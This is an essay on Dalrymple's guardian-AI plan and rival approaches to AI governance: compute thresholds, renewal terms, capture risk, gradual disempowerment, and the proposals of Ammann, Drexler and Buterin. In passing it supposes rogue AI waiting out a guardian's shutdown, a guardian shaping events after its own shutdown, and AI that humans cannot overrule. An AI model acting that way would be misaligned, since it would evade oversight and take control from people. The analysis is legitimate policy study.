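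Thresholds are still useful for ordinary regulation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends them as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, because regulators can measure computing power early and outsiders can verify it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the alternatives, such as the number of users or the money spent, are even worse guides to what a model can do. A filter can be wrong sometimes, since a model slightly over the line just gets evaluated, but a limit that is supposed to keep decisive AI out of the wrong hands must rarely be wrong.

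Governments' powers today are mostly of the first kind. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold to identify models that may pose large risks, and lets the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also restrict a dangerous model's access to the European market, but can't stop a company from training one on another continent. In the United States, proposals to let the federal government block dangerous models have not become law.

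How much central authority the plan needs therefore depends on how long defenders take to harden the world. If they could do it in three years, inspectors might only have to watch the largest data centres, and several rival governments could share the work. If it takes fifteen, governments may have to choose between policing research and policing ordinary computers, and either would require far more power over people's lives than Dalrymple asked for.

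## Would the result last, and would it stay multipolar?

Dalrymple meant the system he described in 2022-23 as a stopgap. Whether it could end on schedule depends on how quickly people learn to build AI they would trust with much more, and on whether the world could still cope without the system. Keeping many independent powers is harder still, because a guardian AI might prevent every catastrophe in its specification while most governments, and eventually most humans, lost their influence.

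### A stopgap or an end state?

In the 2022 post, davidad suggested that the founding coalition choose the time limit by weighing the risk that a long one could lock in some kinds of harm against the risk that a short one might run out before researchers had solved a more ambitious form of alignment. He told a reader that he would prefer AI that people could trust as a virtuous moral agent, but was afraid somebody would build artificial general intelligence first. He thought humanity would eventually need the more ambitious form of alignment "on pain of astronomical waste".

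The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was apparently the reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explanation who called the plan a stable end state. His reason was that the OAA can't safely automate safety research. An engineer can specify that a bridge must carry 40 tonnes, and a program can check a design against that, but nobody can yet specify what a correct account of human values would look like, because finding one is the point of the research. People would therefore have to do much of the work themselves, with assistants no smarter than they are, and it might take far longer than a few decades.

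If people have to live with the system indefinitely, it needs to be useful. Greenblatt asked how it would handle household robots, software for people's own computers, and designs for manufactured goods, or, if these were out of scope, why that was acceptable. As a minimum test, he proposed a very efficient robot factory designed by a superintelligence.

Dalrymple described something similar in his 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. A superintelligence would run a factory that builds other factories, which in turn make protective masks. The proof would only have to show that the robots make masks and not other things, such as drones. This approach works well for masks but less well for Greenblatt's factory if its robots are meant to do many different jobs, because the versatility that makes them valuable also makes their safety much harder to prove.

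In the same interview, Dalrymple described a very strict version, in which a superintelligence in a sealed computing environment would solve only problems with a single correct answer, so it would have no freedom to hide anything in its reply. To make the best mask design unique, for example, people might need a ranked list of 50 criteria, most of them only to break ties. He guessed that tasks people could specify this tightly produce 5 to 12 per cent of GDP.

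In Dalrymple's 2024 game theory, rivals who would accept this system as a ten-year stopgap would probably refuse it as a permanent arrangement. Players accept restrictions mainly for what comes after them. If the restrictions never ended, players would keep only the value they get while restricted, or 5 to 12 per cent if the GDP estimate is a rough guide. That is well below the roughly 28 per cent at which the model stops being a deadlock.

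An end state also has to be far more reliable than a temporary guardian. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) distinguishes four ways humanity could survive: science fails to produce extremely powerful AI, people ban the research, powerful AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable AIs whose goals would. The 2022-23 guardian would mostly detect and disable dangerous AI, until somebody learned to build AI with better goals. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting 15 years, its annual risk of failure must stay below about 0.7 per cent. For the same chance of lasting a thousand years, the limit is about 0.01 per cent.

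The stopgap reading fits Dalrymple's own statements much better, but the technologies might arrive in the wrong order for it. Kolly and Segerie thought AI that could help with alignment research would be much easier to build than the world model the OAA needs. Dalrymple said in 2026 that delegating the search for new alignment techniques to AI seemed within reach that year. If so, the research that the guardian was supposed to make time for could be well under way before anyone had built the guardian.

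### Who would renew it?

A term of decades could leave a flawed specification in force for too long, but the weekly terms in the 2023 explanation would create a different problem. The guardian would need 779 renewals in 15 years. If each had a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, the chance that all of them succeeded would be

0.999⁷⁷⁹ ≈ 46 per cent.

The coalition could set separate periods for the specification and the policy. For example, its members might renegotiate the specification every five years, while a new policy started automatically each week under the same specification. People could then correct technical mistakes quickly without renegotiating the specification each week. But the automatic restarts would keep a bad specification in force for up to five years.

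A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* pointed out that rogue AI can also wait for the guardian to stop. Blocking unapproved AI solves the problem only while the guardian is running.

The shutdown timer makes the handover harder, because nothing that happens after the deadline affects the policy's score. A plan that dismantles a rogue project scores the same as one that delays it until the day after the deadline. The coalition would therefore need to add a condition, such as that the world's defences must be able to run for six months without the guardian. Checking this requires a world model that covers those six months. The condition also rewards the guardian for shaping events after its shutdown, which the timer was meant to discourage.

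Somebody also has to protect the world while the representatives negotiate, and Kolly and Segerie don't say who. If the old policy stayed in force until its successor was ready, anyone who liked its terms could extend them by delaying the vote. If it expired on schedule, any member able to block its renewal could threaten to leave everyone undefended. The American government has a mild version of the second problem when Congress fails to pass a budget and federal offices close.

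Refusing to renew would become harder with every term. Dalrymple's bargaining rule allows only policies that leave everyone better off than a world without superintelligence. Suppose that at the start, a world without superintelligence is worth 0 to each of two blocs, and a proposed policy is worth 12 to Bloc A and −3 to Bloc B. The rule excludes the policy. Twenty years later, people have forgotten how to run power grids without the guardian, and rogue AI is more capable, so a world without the guardian is now worth −10 to each bloc. The same policy would leave Bloc B 7 points better off than that world, so the rule allows it.

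The representatives could keep using the original baseline, but after 20 years nobody would know what the world would otherwise have been like. Regular rehearsals might help more. If each region ran without the guardian for one month a year, people would keep the necessary skills and find out what had come to depend on it. The rehearsals would cost money and carry some risk, but a government can't credibly vote against the guardian unless it can get through a planned month without it.

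The timer lets people change course only if, as Dalrymple says, the specification keeps most of them "physically and mentally intact". They would also need enough practical independence to change course.

### Would members stay, and could outsiders catch up?

A multipolar order is stable only if its members don't gain by leaving and nobody outside it can catch up without being noticed. In the 2022-23 version, a country could leave the coalition, but the guardian would still block that country's unapproved AI. This makes the arrangement durable but reduces the independence that a multipolar world is supposed to preserve.

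The 2024 version relies on members wanting to stay, and Dalrymple no longer thinks enough of them would. In the 2026 interview, he gave two reasons why an agreement to slow down the most advanced AI had stopped making sense to the main players. First, alignment had gone better than he expected, so they had less to fear from their own systems. Second, he cited a late 2025 Reuters report about a large Chinese programme to make advanced chips without the Dutch company ASML, whose machines the industry depends on. He argued that even if the programme failed, China's leaders had enough reason to believe in it to reject a slowdown.

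He still considered a narrower deal with China feasible. Both governments could agree to keep the most capable models behind safeguards instead of releasing their weights publicly. They could keep competing economically and militarily, so neither would give up what it most wanted. Such a deal might well last, but it would do little about the danger from the two governments' own military AI.

Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. Dalrymple pointed out that a data centre can be hidden under a mountain, and that it produces nothing like the seismic waves or fallout of a nuclear test. A register of chips would help only if it included those in hidden data centres. He expected the gap between the leading powers to shrink from months to weeks or even days, and thought it might not be obvious when one overtook another.

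Dalrymple saw an advantage in this, because a race that never ends has no winner to take over the world, and a government that can't measure its rival's strength has a good reason not to attack. But he also described how it could fail. One side, believing it has a wonder weapon, could strike and find that its opponent has one too, leaving both in a war of attrition like the First World War. The balance lasts only as long as every government that thinks it is ahead is unsure enough to hold back.

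### Could someone capture the guardian?

Rulers have always needed soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can resign or leak documents. If machines do these jobs, that check on their power disappears. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that whoever controls all the AIs won't need humans. He imagined one to five companies, each with a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, so that roughly ten minds would decide almost everything.

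*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a related outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down. Carvalho presents this as a serious but unlikely risk.

The OAA defends against one kind of capture. If an engineer secretly trained the planner to favour a particular general, the checker should reject any plan that broke the specification on the general's behalf. But a group that controlled the specification could openly change the rules at the next renewal, and the checker would then prove that the guardian obeyed the new rules. Theft is another danger. Kokotajlo said security experts at major AI companies assume China has probably already penetrated those companies. Dalrymple wanted much stricter security than these companies have, but a planetary guardian would also be a much more attractive target.

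Spreading control among several guardians would help. Suppose each guardian independently has a 10 per cent chance of falling under somebody's control. The chance of losing control then drops from 10 per cent with one guardian to about 0.9 per cent with five, if three must agree before they can act. But if all five run on the same model and it has a hidden flaw, one successful attack may work on all of them, which would bring the chance back to 10 per cent.

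Dalrymple wanted varied model weights in his AI council for this reason. He thought the United Nations had too many members to agree on changes to global rules and a dictatorship had too few. His range of five to thirty-one members came from an analysis he did years earlier and never wrote up.

Kokotajlo's ten minds are well within that range, but he finds them alarming because nobody can yet choose their values. A group of the right size can still represent very few people. Dalrymple himself put the chance of a "somewhat dystopian concentration of power" at 20 to 30 per cent, even though he had become optimistic about avoiding outright catastrophe.

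### Would humans keep real influence?

Humans could lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Ammann and others, argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces humans in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after human interests. Each replacement may make sense on its own, and there may be no group powerful enough to stop the overall trend.

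David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, drew a historical comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, knew the right people and could see what was happening, but they still missed out on most of the new wealth. Kings similarly went from absolute rulers to figureheads. A lack of legal rights or information does not by itself explain why either group lost its position.

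Boundaries offer no more protection here than against an economic takeover. A finance ministry might replace its economists with AI, and its minister might later follow the AI's advice on everything. Citizens could still vote, but their government would no longer depend on their work or their taxes. Politicians might notice and change course, but governments have acted slowly on climate change despite decades of scientific warnings.

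A commenter on Dalrymple's 2023 list expected AI to have largely automated science and the economy by the time anyone could build the OAA. In that case, the human representatives would enter the first negotiation with much less bargaining power than the plan assumes.

One advantage of a single planetary policy is that it could enforce a rule that humans must make certain decisions, and no country would lose business to a rival that ignored the rule. In a multipolar world, competition protects countries from a global ruler, but it can also push humans out of government, because a government that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't.

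In 2026 Dalrymple called the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "100% inevitable" over the next century or so. He didn't think this was necessarily bad, because people can flourish without being in charge. That is a defensible view of happiness, but the shutdown timer is there so that humans can change their minds, which is worth little if their decisions no longer have any effect.

### Ammann's coalitions

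Nora Ammann's alternative tries to avoid both a global ruler and destructive competition, dangers she called domination and chaos in the Future of Life Institute's January 2026 podcast *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes*. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay she wrote with Claude Opus 4.5, explains how her alternative would work. She assumes that AI will keep improving fairly gradually and that no single actor will dominate for at least a few more years.

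She wants humans and AIs to form coalitions whose members can easily make deals that benefit everyone involved. Many such deals never happen because it costs too much to find the right people, work out what they want, negotiate, and check that everyone keeps their word. AI representatives could do much of this work cheaply. Tamper-evident sensors and secure hardware could show whether members were keeping their promises without exposing their secrets.

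The coalition would spend part of its gains on defences to deter attacks, and part on benefits for its members to encourage others to join. A powerful AI might cooperate because it was well aligned, because it gained more from trade than from war, or because getting resources elsewhere in the universe was easier than fighting over the Earth. One reader doubted this last reason, because AIs that copied themselves quickly might behave like algae, which compete for contested water even when there is open water elsewhere.

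Bargaining also favours people who already have something to offer. Ammann acknowledges this, and gives the example of Alice, who starts with 2 units of resources, and Bob, who starts with 1. If both double their resources every year, Bob stays one year behind Alice. But if Bob's resources grow by only 90 per cent a year while Alice's still double, after twenty years she has about 5.6 times as much as he does. Someone who lives by selling labour that AI can do for almost nothing may start with no resources to double.

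Ammann says her plan would fail if one actor had a decisive strategic advantage. The plan also depends on defence being reasonably easy. Her best guess is that it is, and she argues for acting on that assumption because there may not be much anyone can do if it is false. One commenter disagreed, saying that even if attack were so easy that nobody could defend against it, people might still agree not to develop the technology, or give a central authority the power to stop it. Both options would bring back the enforcement problems that her coalitions were meant to reduce.

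Dalrymple's 2026 plan is similar. Aligned AIs would prove things to one another and join forces against rogue ones. Companies would send their AI agents to the coalition because the companies would benefit from membership, and the agents would spend some of their time on public goods such as verified operating systems. He admitted that how the coalition would start was "a bit of a gap in my strategy".

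### Drexler's steerable AI

Eric Drexler has extended his open agency model to the world as a whole. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which combines 27 articles written over two years, treats intelligence as a resource that people can direct through structured workflows. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* says this outlook rests partly on a deep rejection of anthropomorphism.

Drexler expects steerable AI to let people build far more, far faster. Countries would then have less to gain by fighting over existing wealth, and uncertainty about their rivals' capabilities would give them another reason to cooperate. To help countries verify agreements, *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) proposes structured transparency, which reveals only the information needed for a particular purpose. For instance, an inspection system might confirm that a factory makes no missiles without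 disclosing what it does make. Countries could reassure one another this way without giving a central agency information it could abuse. The proposal still faces hard problems of computing requirements, reliability and trust.

Abundance wouldn't satisfy rivals who care mainly about being ahead of each other. Steerable AI is also as useful to a dictator as to anyone else.

Dalrymple now prefers AI with its own moral judgement, which would refuse to let anyone use it for harm. That would protect people from a dictator who would otherwise have obedient machines, but humans couldn't always overrule the AI when they thought it was wrong. Drexler's approach keeps humans in control, so its safety depends on who those humans are.

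### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin proposes speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, especially those that don't require a powerful authority. He calls this d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects a period of war, followed by rule by the strongest. He wants tools that keep people safe even if the good side isn't in charge.

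He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. People already have air filters, and a software update lets their pocket testers recognise the new virus. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. The outbreak disappears within two months, without compulsory measures.

Critics told Buterin that this would be fine if the world had 50 years, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. He found that the most compelling argument against his position. If good defences would arrive too late, people may also have to slow down the dangerous technology.

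He first suggests making the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe legally liable for the damage, which would give everyone a reason to improve their security. If that isn't enough, he would like the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed a permission each week. The signatures would apply to every device, so no one could practically switch off a rival's chips and keep their own running.

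The design is clever because someone who controlled one body could stop the chips but couldn't keep them running without the other two. But a plan for decentralised defence would then depend on all three bodies signing every week, and any one of them could halt much of the world economy by refusing, even if it refused because of a mistake or blackmail.

Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. In five years, he reckons, a laptop will probably be able to do anything a supercomputer can do today. A pause is therefore useful only if people use it to build defences, and Dalrymple offered the OAA on the same terms. Those defences would also have to work against threats that strongly favour the attacker. Countries can't reliably block a nuclear attack, for example, so they rely mainly on deterring one.

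Others want the slowdown to last much longer. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a July proposal for an international deal, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, under which developing superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Companies in several countries would continue to make progress, but slowly, which is closer to a multipolar world than one guardian would be. The slowdown would also give defenders about as much time as Dalrymple once hoped to have. He now thinks the chance for such a deal has gone, unless a major warning frightens governments into changing their minds.
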